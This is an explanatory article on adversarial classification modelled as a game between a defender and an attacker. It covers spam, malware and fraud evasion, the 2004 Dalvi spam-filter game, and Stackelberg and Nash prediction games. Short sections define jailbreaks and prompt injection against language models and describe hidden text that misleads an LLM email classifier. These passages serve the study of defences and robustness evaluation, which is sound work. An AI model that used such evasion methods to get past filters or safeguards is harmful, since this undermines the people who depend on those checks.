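# Adversarial classification as a game, and what it teaches about measuring language model robustness

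## Classifiers, attackers and the game theory needed

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, usually after learning from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. In adversarial classification, someone alters the inputs so that the classifier mislabels them. Email providers, antivirus firms and card issuers run classifiers against people who lose money whenever the program is right. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli) traces the field to 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The problem has since taken a new form with large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and place filters around them, and other people search for wordings that get through.

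The standard way to test a classifier is to train it on part of the labelled data and count its errors on the rest. That count is a good forecast so long as the inputs to come resemble the inputs already collected. Where someone gains by getting past the classifier, the resemblance tends not to last. The attacks at issue here are cases of evasion, which means changing an input at the time of use, not the training data, so that the classifier gets it wrong. (Tampering with the training data goes by the name of poisoning and is a separate subject.)

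Spam is the oldest example. Early naive Bayes filters, which add up the evidence word by word, did well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up telltale ones with punctuation. Spammers still use similar tactics. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which draws on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes senders padding their emails with irrelevant text and making it transparent or shrinking it to nothing, so that only the filter reads it.

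Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how such changes affect the accuracy of spam classifiers. The dataset had 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam, each represented by which of 54 words it contained. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) classified 94.6% of the emails correctly before the attack and 66.3% after it. A filter that let everything through would have scored 60.6%. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 68.1% for logistic regression, from 90.5% to 76.4% for a neural network, and from 89.1% to 77.4% for naive Bayes. The attack exactly reversed the ranking of the four classifiers, so anyone who chose by accuracy on the clean test would have picked the one least accurate under attack.

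Malware developers can test their programs against detectors before releasing them. VirusTotal is a website that runs an uploaded file through more than fifty antivirus engines and reports which of them flag it. Huang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, searched 153 million submissions to the site and identified 1,623 cases, across 83 countries, in which developers uploaded a program, read the report, altered the program and uploaded it again. 64% of the programs got past every engine when first submitted. Graziano, Canali and colleagues, in *Needles in a Haystack*, found developers doing the same on a public sandbox, a sealed environment in which anyone can run a suspect program and watch what it does.

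Card fraudsters, too, learn to avoid whatever gave them away before. Suppose an issuer's classifier has learned that thieves make one large purchase soon after stealing a card. A thief who makes six small purchases instead gets through, but he has to make more trips, and the owner is more likely to cancel the card before he finishes. These drawbacks are his modification cost, which is the effort, money or usefulness an attacker gives up by changing an input. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) works out a similar fraud game using a public set of real card data.

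Attackers can modify their inputs with very little effort. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had doctored to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using optimisation.

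### Why this differs from ordinary drift

Data also change for innocent reasons, and machine learning researchers call this concept drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) repeats a useful division of malware changes into three kinds. Malware writers fix bugs and add functions, and the compilers and libraries they use also change. The third kind, and the only adversarial one, is when they pack, encrypt or otherwise disguise their programs to avoid detectors.

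Some learning methods are built for drift, but Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that these methods do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". This matters when choosing between two classifiers. Under ordinary drift, both will face the same inputs, because the company's choice of product does not affect next year's compilers. Testing both on the most recent data is then a fair comparison, and regular retraining is a reasonable remedy. Under adversarial change, each classifier will face inputs that people made to get past that particular classifier, and no collection of past data contains those inputs. Retraining helps for a while, but attackers can then adapt to the retrained classifier.

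The two kinds of change are easy to confuse. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) trained a malware classifier on samples that had appeared by September 2019 and tested it on samples from the months that followed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. Attackers may have caused part of that drop, but any evasion in those samples was aimed at other detectors, because this classifier did not exist in 2020. An attacker who targeted it directly could presumably lower the score further.

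The same objection applies to a static attack set, which is a fixed list of known attacks reused against every defence. It measures how well a defence withstands attacks that were designed for other targets. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defence he faces.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and how to count them

The two main forms of attack on language models differ in who attacks whom. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The user is the attacker, the developer is the defender, and the people who may be harmed are usually outside the conversation. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. Here the user is on the defender's side and, as Vassilev and colleagues note, is in many cases the one harmed. Prompt injection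 is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as text.

Writers do not use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" consistently. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained of people who write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and in a note titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* he criticised an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy for filing one under the other. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks" and calls attacks by a third party "indirect prompt injection". The distinction matters to an evaluator because the defender's options differ. A developer can refuse or ban a user who attempts jailbreaks, but if the defence against prompt injection is to refuse to read an email, the user who wanted it summarised doesn't get the summary.

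Spammers' hidden text resembles prompt injection. Cisco Talos gave the full source of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, which labelled it a request for action. When the email also contained invisible text, the model labelled it "Schedule Meeting". The invisible text contained no instructions for the model, so this was evasion of a language model classifier rather than prompt injection.

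Two numbers matter most in judging a defence. One is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals achieved within a stated number of attempts or amount of computation. That limit is easy to omit, but the rate means little without it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker's success rate against the same defence is 1% with one attempt and 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, with a hundred.

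A false positive is a harmless input that the defence blocks. Because most inputs are harmless, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Saul and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 programs, half of them malicious, from reports of their behaviour. It caught 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs, which the researchers considered too many for practical use. If one file in a hundred is malicious, such a detector would raise about 96 correct alarms and 871 false ones per 10,000 files.

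Neither number means much without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. Biggio and Roli organise theirs around the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Game theory also models the defender's choices.

### A filter game with two moves each

Suppose a company, the defender, runs a filter in front of a service and can set it to strict or lenient. An attacker chooses to attack or abstain. He loses 1 by preparing an attack. The attack gains him 4 against the lenient filter and nothing against the strict one, so his net payoff is 3 or −1. The defender loses 10 when an attack gets through the lenient filter. With the strict filter, the defender loses 2 to false positives whether or not anyone attacks, and another 2 to cleanup if someone does. In each cell of the table, the defender's payoff comes first.

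| | Attack | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | −4, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Lenient** | −10, 3 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the filter is strict, the attacker's best response is to abstain, which gives him 0 instead of −1. If he abstains, the defender's best response is to make the filter lenient, which avoids the false positives. He then does best to attack, which makes strict her best response again, so the cycle repeats without end.

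A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Because of the circle just described, no cell of the table is an equilibrium. There is one, though, if the players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing among their actions at random with set probabilities. If the defender is strict with probability p, attacking gives the attacker −p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 4p on average, and abstaining gives him 0. He is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, so p = 3/4. If he attacks with probability q, the strict filter gives the defender −4q − 2(1 − q) = −2 − 2q on average, and the lenient one gives her −10q. These are equal when q = 1/4. In equilibrium, then, she is strict three quarters of the time and he attacks one quarter of the time, with average payoffs of −2.5 for her and 0 for him.

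Each player's probabilities depend only on the other player's payoffs. If the harm a successful attack does to the defender doubled from 10 to 20, she would be strict just as often, but the attacker would attack less often, one time in nine. A low rate of observed attacks may therefore reflect how much the defender stands to lose more than how good her filter is.

So far neither player has seen the other's choice before making his own. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first, and a follower sees the commitment and responds. If the defender openly commits to the strict filter, the attacker abstains and she gets −2, which is better than −2.5. She can do better still by committing to the mix, using the strict filter three quarters of the time. The attacker is then indifferent between attacking and abstaining. If he abstains, she incurs false positives only three quarters of the time and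 gets −1.5, but if he attacks, she gets −5.5. In practice she would use the strict filter slightly more often, say 76% of the time, so that he does worse by attacking than by abstaining, and accept −1.52.

A more cautious defender may not want to rely on the attacker acting sensibly. She can instead use the minimax strategy, which makes her worst possible outcome as good as it can be. Her worst payoff is −4 under the strict filter and −10 under the lenient one. Mixing the two does not help, because an attack is the worse case under any mix and her loss from an attack is smallest when she is always strict, so the best payoff she can guarantee is −4.

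In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The filter game is not zero-sum, because when the filter is strict and nobody attacks, the defender loses 2 and the attacker gains nothing. If his payoffs are changed so that he gains whatever she loses, attacking becomes his best response to either filter. He gets 4 instead of 2 against the strict filter, and 10 instead of 0 against the other. Her best choice is then the strict filter, which gives her −4, the minimax figure again. Planning for the worst case therefore amounts to assuming that the attacker wants her losses for their own sake, including those from false positives, and most spammers do not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) offers a compromise in which the defender does not know whether she faces an attacker or an innocent party, and her loss equals the other player's gain only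 if that player is an attacker.

The same strict filter gets different scores depending on what the attacker does. It scores −2 if the attacker sees it and stays away, −2.5 against the attacker's Nash equilibrium strategy, and −4 in the worst case. The lenient filter scores a perfect 0 on past data that contain no attacks, and −10 once an attacker has noticed it. A robustness score therefore applies to a defence together with an assumed game, and a report that gives the score without describing the game is incomplete.

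The assumptions are at least plausible for spam or card fraud, where the attacker wants money, attacks cost him something, and he gives up when they are no longer profitable. It is less clear what a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot gains, what he loses by trying again, whether he sees the defence before he moves, or whether anything would deter him. It is therefore also unclear which game, if any, describes attacks on language models.

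## Writing down what each side gains and pays: the spam filter game of 2004

The payoffs in the two-by-two filter game were given. For a real filter, someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is for the defender, how much a delivered email is worth to the spammer, and how much he loses by disguising it. Dalvi and colleagues specified these payoffs for spam in 2004, and later games of adversarial classification mostly reuse the same elements.

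The defender trains a filter, C, on labelled emails. The spammer picks a rule, A, that turns each email x into a version A(x), and the filter receives only that version. He can alter his own spam but not other people's legitimate mail. Each player wants the highest average payoff over the emails that arrive:

Defender: Σ P(x, y) × [U(C(A(x)), y) − V(x)]

Spammer: Σ P(x, y) × [G(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

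The sum runs over all emails x and their true classes y, and P(x, y) is the probability of each combination. U is the defender's payoff from the filter's decision, and V is the cost of measuring the features on which the decision rests. Reading the words in an email costs next to nothing, but Dalvi and colleagues also had counter-terrorism in mind, where collecting one more feature can take many staff and intrude on people's privacy. G is the spammer's gain from the decision. W is his modification cost, the sum of the costs of the separate changes he makes. For their experiments they chose these payoffs, from which the spammer still has to subtract W:

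| | Defender | Spammer |
|---|---|---|
| **Spam blocked** | 1 | 0 |
| **Spam delivered** | −1 | 20 |
| **Legitimate email delivered** | 1 | 0 |
| **Legitimate email blocked** | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The game is not zero-sum. The defender's worst outcome, a blocked legitimate email, does not benefit the spammer, and the money the spammer spends on disguises does not go to the defender.

### The cheapest disguise

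The filter is naive Bayes, and its score for an email is the logarithm of the odds that the email is spam:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Each term in the sum is the log-odds of one feature, here the presence or absence of one word. A word that occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate emails adds log 10, or about 2.3. A word that occurs in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate emails subtracts about 1.6.

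The defender's payoffs determine how likely an email must be to be spam before she blocks it. If p is the probability that it is spam, blocking it gives her p − 10(1 − p) on average, and delivering it gives her (1 − p) − p. Blocking is better when the odds, p/(1 − p), exceed 5.5, which means a probability of about 85%. If the false-positive penalty rises from 10 to 1,000, the odds must exceed 500.5, or a probability of about 99.8%.

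The spammer wants to bring the score down to the threshold as cheaply as he can. Call the distance g, and suppose that change i lowers the score by rᵢ and costs wᵢ. He sets dᵢ to 1 if he makes the change and to 0 if he does not, and his problem is to

minimise Σ wᵢdᵢ, subject to Σ rᵢdᵢ ≥ g.

This is an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. If the lowest possible cost is less than the gain from getting through, he makes the changes. Otherwise he leaves the email as it is.

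Suppose an email scores 3.2 above the threshold. The spammer can add three innocent words, which lower the score by 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 and cost 1 each. The best two lower it by only 2.7, so he needs all three, which put the email 0.3 below the threshold at a total cost of 3. If a delivered email is worth 20 to him, he sends the disguised version and gains 17. If it is worth only 2, he gives up because the disguise costs more than it earns.

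When every word costs the same, the spammer can add the most innocent words first, but unequal costs make the problem harder. Suppose a word's cost is its number of letters, and he can add a six-letter word that lowers the email's score by 3.0, a five-letter word that lowers it by 2.0 and a four-letter word that lowers it by 1.2. The six-letter word lowers the score most, both in total and per letter, but it is not quite enough alone, and adding either of the others brings the total to at least ten letters. The two shorter words together lower the score by 3.2, which is enough, and use only nine letters. With hundreds of candidates there are far too many combinations to try, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

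Dalvi and colleagues avoided this problem by rounding each word's effect. If the effects are rounded to multiples of 0.1, the gap of 3.2 becomes 32 steps. A program can then go through the words one at a time and record, for each number of steps from 1 to 32, the lowest cost of closing the gap by that much with the words considered so far. For 100 words, that makes 3,200 entries instead of 2^100 combinations. This technique is called dynamic programming, and finer rounding brings the answer as close to the exact one as the spammer likes. When the spammer's cost was counted per letter, finding his best disguise took about half a second per email.

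### Where the costs come from

Only the ratio of gain to cost affects what this spammer does. If he gains 20 for a delivered email and pays 1 per word, he can afford about 20 words, and he would behave the same if both figures doubled. Dalvi and colleagues chose these figures without data on what spammers earn or spend.

The cost is meant to cover lost usefulness as well as effort. The 2004 paper says a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell his product. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) objects that many later game models leave this out. The attacker in such a model only has to evade the classifier, so he may end up sending emails identical to legitimate ones, which would always get through but would not sell his product. The 2025 paper points out that real spam and fraudulent payments are unlikely to be such perfect copies.

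Rewording spam to get past a filter can be cheap. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, paid 0.17 cents per email to have a language model reword old spam. The filter SpamAssassin then let through 9.4% of the reworded emails with their original headers and 73.7% of those with most header information removed.

An attacker's effort can also be measured in time instead of money. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, scored changes to phishing websites by how long they take to have an effect, because most phishing campaigns last less than three days. Changes that a phisher can make within a day or so, such as installing a free security certificate, score 1 or 2, while those that take weeks, such as building up traffic to the site,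 score 4 or 8. The researchers then found the lowest-scoring disguise that would get past each of four classifiers, using 300 phishing sites that all four had caught. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test data ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median score needed to evade them was 2 for all four.

When Allagan and colleagues doubled the cost of the quick changes for one of the classifiers, the median cost also doubled, from 2 to 4. Doubling the cost of the slow changes left the median at 2, because phishers did not need them. The median of 2 therefore depends partly on the chosen unit. The finding that a few low-cost changes decide the outcome is more durable. More than 80% of the edits in the lowest-cost disguises were to three of the thirty features. The data are old and the features hand-made, so those three may no longer matter.

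A classifier can do badly if its designer misjudges which changes are easy for the other side to make. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, proved that for any two different cost functions of a common type, there are data on which a linear classifier makes no mistakes under one and does no better than a coin toss under the other. They constructed those data to be as unfavourable as possible, but they also found large losses in accuracy with ordinary bell-shaped data, especially when the cost function was wrong about the direction in which people could most easily change their features. In their game, unlike the spam game, honest people also alter their features to get a better decision, as loan applicants do.

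Even so, the basic form has lasted. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions whether people respond so rationally, but it still starts from the gain from a favourable decision minus the cost of changing one's features. A comparable cost is much less clear for an attacker rewording a prompt than for a spammer or phisher changing a message.

### Working back to the original email

The defender can use the spammer's calculation against him. He does not touch legitimate mail or change the proportion of spam, so the attack alters only one thing she needs to know, which is how often a given text turns up as spam. For an email x′, the new probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the originals that he would have turned into x′:

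P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x for which A(x) = x′

The sum includes the email x′ itself only if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. He would do so if the plain filter already delivers it, or if disguising it would cost him more than he would gain.

Checking every possible original would take far too long, but the filter can narrow the search by assuming that the spammer makes only the changes he needs. Suppose the disguised email from the earlier example arrives, 0.3 below the threshold. Without the weakest of the three added words it would be 0.5 above, so a spammer had a reason to add that word. If the email also contains a word that lowers the score by only 0.2, it would still get through without that word, so the spammer would not have added it. This check leaves a short list of suspicious words. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues added up the probabilities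 of only those versions of the email with a single change undone, which understates the sum but worked well. The adversary-aware filter then compares the result with the probability that a legitimate sender wrote the same text, and picks the decision with the higher expected payoff.

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extended this step to other kinds of classifier. They also assigned a probability to each possible original, since a defender is seldom sure what the attacker would do.

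### The test on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a public collection of 2,893 emails. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, had assembled it because publishing a real inbox would violate the privacy of the people in it. They combined 2,412 messages from a moderated mailing list for linguists with 481 spam emails that Androutsopoulos had received. The mailing list messages are more specialised than most people's mail, which probably makes it easier to find words that strongly indicate a legitimate email.

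Androutsopoulos and colleagues also explain why the penalties for false positives differ so much. If the filter deletes whatever it blocks, they consider losing one legitimate email as bad as delivering 999 spam emails. If it returns blocked emails with a request to resend them to a private address, they consider blocking a legitimate email as bad as delivering 9 spam emails.

The simulated spammer had three ways to disguise an email. He could add words at a cost of 1 each, add words at 0.1 per letter, or replace words with synonyms from a dictionary at 1 each. With the penalty for a false positive set at 10, the two filters made these errors:

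| Disguise | Filter | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate emails blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain | 94 | 2 |
| Added words | Plain | 481 | 2 |
| Added words | Aware | 93 | 0 |
| Added words, paid by the letter | Plain | 477 | 2 |
| Added words, paid by the letter | Aware | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | Plain | 408 | 2 |
| Synonyms | Aware | 164 | 1 |

Once the spammer could add words, the plain filter caught no spam. Its accuracy was still 83.3%, because most of the emails were legitimate. Using no filter would have given an accuracy of 83.4%. The attack reduced the defender's average payoff per email from 0.93 to 0.66 with the plain filter. With the aware filter, the average payoff under attack was 0.94.

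Synonyms helped the spammer less against the plain filter, since many words have few substitutes, but more against the aware one. The comparison with the 94 misses before the attack is not exact, because the researchers represented an email by the word in each position for the synonym test but recorded only which words it contained for the other two.

Without an attack, the aware filter blocked fewer legitimate emails than the plain one did. The spammer would hardly ever send an email that the plain filter blocks if he could easily disguise it, so the aware filter treats such an email as legitimate when it arrives undisguised. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Adversarial Classification*, found the same fall in false positives, for the same reason, with a related filter and a different collection of emails.

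The figures for the aware filter need careful reading because the simulated spammer was exactly the one it had been built for. He followed the procedure assumed in the filter's calculations, with the same gains and costs, so the filter could reconstruct his changes. That is why, when he added words, it had almost the same number of misses as the plain filter had before any attack: 93 against 94 at a penalty of 10, 123 against 124 at 100, and 164 against 165 at 1,000.

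The spammer also believed that he faced the plain filter, so his emails were adaptive attacks on that filter but closer to a static attack set for the aware one. If he had known about the aware filter, he could have added a few extra words. In the example, he adds three words and lands 0.3 below the threshold. Two more words that lower the score by 0.7 each would put the email 1.7 below. If no word in the email lowers the score by more than 1.5, removing any one of them still leaves it under the threshold. No word then looks like one that a spammer minimizing his cost would have added, so the aware filter finds no disguised original and delivers the email. The spammer's cost is 5 instead of 3, for a gain of 20. The 93 misses are therefore the result against one particular spammer, and a better-informed one could have got more emails through.

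### Playing the game repeatedly

The next experiment let the spammer respond. In each round, he trained a naive Bayes model on the decisions of the defender's latest filter and worked out his best disguise against that model. The defender then built a new aware filter to counter the disguise. Dalvi and colleagues checked that the spammer's model was a reasonable substitute for the filter it copied, and found that the two performed about equally well.

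The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round. But when the spammer disguised his emails by adding words, the game never settled, and the defender's average utility alternated between two values.

This happens because the scores of the added words swing from round to round. Suppose "syntax" is common in legitimate emails and rare in spam, so it lowers an email's spam score. The spammer adds it to his emails. The next model is trained on those emails, and because "syntax" is now common in spam, it no longer lowers the score. The spammer drops it and uses other words. In the following round's data the word is rare in spam again, its score falls, and he goes back to using it. The players cycle, as they did in the two-by-two game. Anyone who measured the filter only in even-numbered rounds would get a stable figure, but it would differ from the figure for odd-numbered rounds.

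Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that a similar cycle can occur in a simpler, zero-sum game. A defender trains a linear classifier, an attacker shifts every feature by up to a fixed amount, the defender retrains on the shifted data, and so on. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. The attacker moves the averages to −0.2 and 0.2, so the retrained classifier gives the feature the opposite weight. The attacker's best response is then to shift the original data the other way, to averages of 0.8 and −0.8, and the next retraining reverses the weight again.

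Balcan and colleagues also proved that their game has a Nash equilibrium, in which the classifier gives no weight to any feature that the attacker can push across in this way. An equilibrium can therefore exist even when players who take turns never settle. The proof does not carry over directly to the spam game, which is not zero-sum and penalizes every change, but the weights in their game flip much as the word scores do in the spam game.

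### Doubts about equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues let the players take turns instead of looking for a Nash equilibrium. They proved that an equilibrium exists in a special case, where every possible alteration of an email either costs one unit or is impossible, but they thought the idea was of little practical use and gave three reasons.

One difficulty was that calculating the equilibrium, even in the special case, requires both players to know the exact probability of every possible email, which neither does. Dalvi and colleagues' own method also assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and that the spammer knows the filter. They admitted that this was unlikely and hoped that rough guesses would do. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of a perfectly informed attacker unrealistic, and how much the attacker knows makes a large difference. In an early test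 described in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), adding random words without any feedback from the filter got only 0.04% of the altered spam delivered.

Computation was another obstacle. A filter's strategy is a decision for every possible email. If the filter looks for five words, there are 2^5, or 32, different emails and 2^32 possible filters, more than four billion. With ten words, the number of filters has 309 digits. The best general methods Dalvi and colleagues knew for finding an equilibrium could take time exponential in the number of strategies. Taking turns avoids this, because each player solves only their own problem against one known opponent. Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, call this approach "forward myopic", meaning that each player answers the other's last move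 without planning for the reply.

Their remaining objection was that an equilibrium strategy is a best response to an opponent who also plays optimally, but real spammers often do not. They wrote that when the opponent plays badly, standard game theory "gives no guidance on how to play".

This last objection also applies to their own filter, which they built on the assumption that the spammer disguises his emails optimally. If a lazy spammer sends the email that scores 3.2 above the threshold without disguising it, the plain filter blocks it, but the aware filter delivers it. A disguise would have cost 3 and earned 20, so the aware filter's formula gives zero probability to a spammer sending that email undisguised. In the test with added words, the spammer could afford to disguise all 387 of the spam emails that the plain filter had caught. If he had sent them undisguised, the formula would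 have let them all through. Dalvi and colleagues report no test of the aware filter on undisguised spam. A defender could block whatever either filter blocks, but this would bring back the plain filter's two false positives.

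## Deciding who moves first: Stackelberg, Nash and worst-case models

Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter take turns, each answering the other's last move. But a company about to release a filter has to decide which reply from the spammer to prepare for. That depends on what the spammer wants and how much he can find out before he writes his emails. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) compared three answers in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*.

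The worst-case model, with its minimax strategy, suits a defender who faces a saboteur, or who needs a guarantee and knows nothing about her opponent. Brückner and Scheffer consider it too pessimistic for most fraud, because a phisher wants to make money rather than maximize the defender's losses. In the Nash and Stackelberg models, each side has its own aims. These two models differ in whether the attacker sees the finished filter before he acts.

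In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer preferred the Stackelberg model for spam because a spammer can test emails against the filter. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) called full knowledge of the filter a usually pessimistic assumption, because email providers and card issuers do not publish the details of their defences. Both points are fair, but they apply to different attackers. Malware developers who checked their programs on VirusTotal before releasing them were close to Stackelberg followers, although they saw only the detectors' verdicts. A spammer who must send a whole campaign before learning anything is closer to a Nash player.

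### The two cost functions

Both papers start from the same costs. The defender, or learner, has n labelled emails. Email i is a list of numbers xᵢ, recording for instance which words it contains, and its class yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. She chooses a list of weights, w. The filter multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·xᵢ, and it blocks the email if the score is positive. The attacker changes xᵢ to xᵢ′. Each player tries to keep these costs low:

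Learner: Σ aᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Attacker: Σ bᵢ m(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ/2n) Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

The learner's loss, ℓ, is large when the score is on the wrong side of zero. The attacker's loss, m, usually grows with the score, because a high score gets his email blocked. The factors aᵢ and bᵢ measure how much email i matters to each player. λ sets the penalty on ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. Ordinary classifiers also penalise large weights, to avoid fitting accidents in the training data. The attacker's second term penalises him for modifying his emails, and ρ sets the size of that penalty.

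Brückner and Scheffer call this attacker the "data generator" because he represents everyone who sends email, including honest people. The 2004 spam game penalized him for each changed word, but here the penalty depends on the squared distance, so many small changes can add less than one large change. Changing one feature by 1 adds 1 to the squared distance, while changing ten features by 0.1 each adds only 0.1. The model allows these fractional changes even though a real email can't contain a tenth of a word. Brückner and colleagues expect this simplification to make the filter more defensive than necessary, though still less so than a worst-case filter.

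In the Stackelberg game, the learner has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over w the largest value of Learner(w, X′) over all X′ in R(w),

where X′ is the full set of altered emails and R(w) contains every X′ that minimises Attacker(w, X′).

This is a bilevel problem. To evaluate a set of weights, she must first work out the attacker's best response to it, and that response changes whenever she adjusts the weights. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all their objectives and constraints are linear.

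### Each email moves along the weight vector

Brückner and Scheffer proved that, under certain conditions, the inner problem has a simple solution. Take a single email x and suppose all emails matter equally to the attacker, so that every bᵢ is 1/n. He then minimises

m(w·x′) + (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖².

Only movement in the direction of w affects the score. Movement at right angles to it costs him something and gains him nothing, so he avoids it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

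x′ = x − (m′/ρ)w,

where m′ is the slope of his loss at the new score. The score changes from w·x to w·x − (m′/ρ)‖w‖².

Even if the filter has thousands of weights, the attacker's response can now be described by one number per email, the distance he moves it along w. The learner can put that number into her own objective and solve a problem with one level. The theorem requires his loss to be smooth and convex, so that it never curves downwards, and assumes that the features can take any value. Standard software then finds a solution efficiently, but it may be only a local optimum, which is better than nearby solutions but not necessarily the best overall. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) aims to find the global optimum for a version of the game with squared losses.

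The simplest case is a linear loss, m(z) = z, whose slope is always 1. The attacker then lowers every score by ‖w‖²/ρ. Suppose the weight vector has norm 2, the cost parameter ρ is 4 and a spam email scores 0.8. The score falls by 4/4 = 1, to −0.2, and the filter delivers the email. If the learner doubles all her weights, the score starts at 1.6, but the norm becomes 4 and the shift becomes 16/4 = 4, so the score ends at −2.4. If she halves the original weights instead, the score starts at 0.4 and falls by 0.25 to 0.15, so the filter still blocks the email.

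Rescaling the weights would not change any decisions without an attacker, since every score keeps its sign. But the shift an attacker causes in the score grows with the square of the weights, while the score itself grows only in proportion to them, so the learner has a reason to keep the weights small. She can't shrink them to almost nothing, because her loss also penalises scores that are barely on the right side of zero.

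Brückner and Scheffer also used a logistic loss, m(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). Its slope approaches zero as the score becomes very low, so the attacker makes little effort for an email that is already likely to get through. The same three filters give these results:

| Norm of the weights | Score before the attack | After, linear loss | After, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.24 |
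| 4 | 1.6 | −2.4 | −0.2 |

Small weights help partly because the attacker in this model gains from every reduction in the score, even when it is already well below zero. A spammer who cared only about delivery would move the email just past the boundary. The distance to the boundary is the score divided by the norm of the weight vector, and it is 0.4 for all three filters. Changing the vector's length doesn't affect this distance, so the learner would have to change its direction to make the spammer move the email further.

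For the linear loss, the solution is a known type of classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) with shifted margins. An ordinary SVM tries to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate email a score of at most −1. The Stackelberg version changes these targets on the training data to at least 1 + κ for spam and at most −(1 − κ) for legitimate email, where κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. If κ is 1, the targets are at least 2 for spam and at most 0 for legitimate email. The attack then lowers every score by 1, which gives both classes the usual margin. As ρ grows, κ shrinks to zero and the classifier approaches an ordinary SVM.

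### Committing without seeing the other side

In the Nash version, the learner cannot count on the attacker responding to her weights, because he does not see them. Brückner and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for an attacker to play a Nash equilibrium only under four conditions, which attacks on language models may not meet:

- Both players move at the same time.
- Both know the two cost functions and all the available actions.
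- Both act so as to minimise their own costs.
- The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

The last condition matters because the players cannot coordinate. If there are two equilibria, the learner may play her part of one while the attacker plays his part of the other, and the combination can be arbitrarily bad for both.

An equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalties on large weights and large changes are strongly convex (they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), and the players choose from bounded, convex sets that include their edges. For the equilibrium to be unique, the two players' losses must also have the same curvature at every score, the product λρ must be large enough, and the attacker's costs for different emails must meet a technical condition on how they depend on one another.

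For the logistic version of the game, with all emails equally important, the condition on the penalties is λ ≥ 1/ρ. If ρ is 4, the learner needs a λ of at least 0.25, and if disguises are easier and ρ is 1, she needs at least 1. Meeting the condition therefore pushes her towards small weights when attacks are easy, as in the Stackelberg game. The assumption of equal curvature is harder to justify. It holds if, say, both players use a logistic loss, but there is no reason why a spammer's losses should curve like an email provider's.

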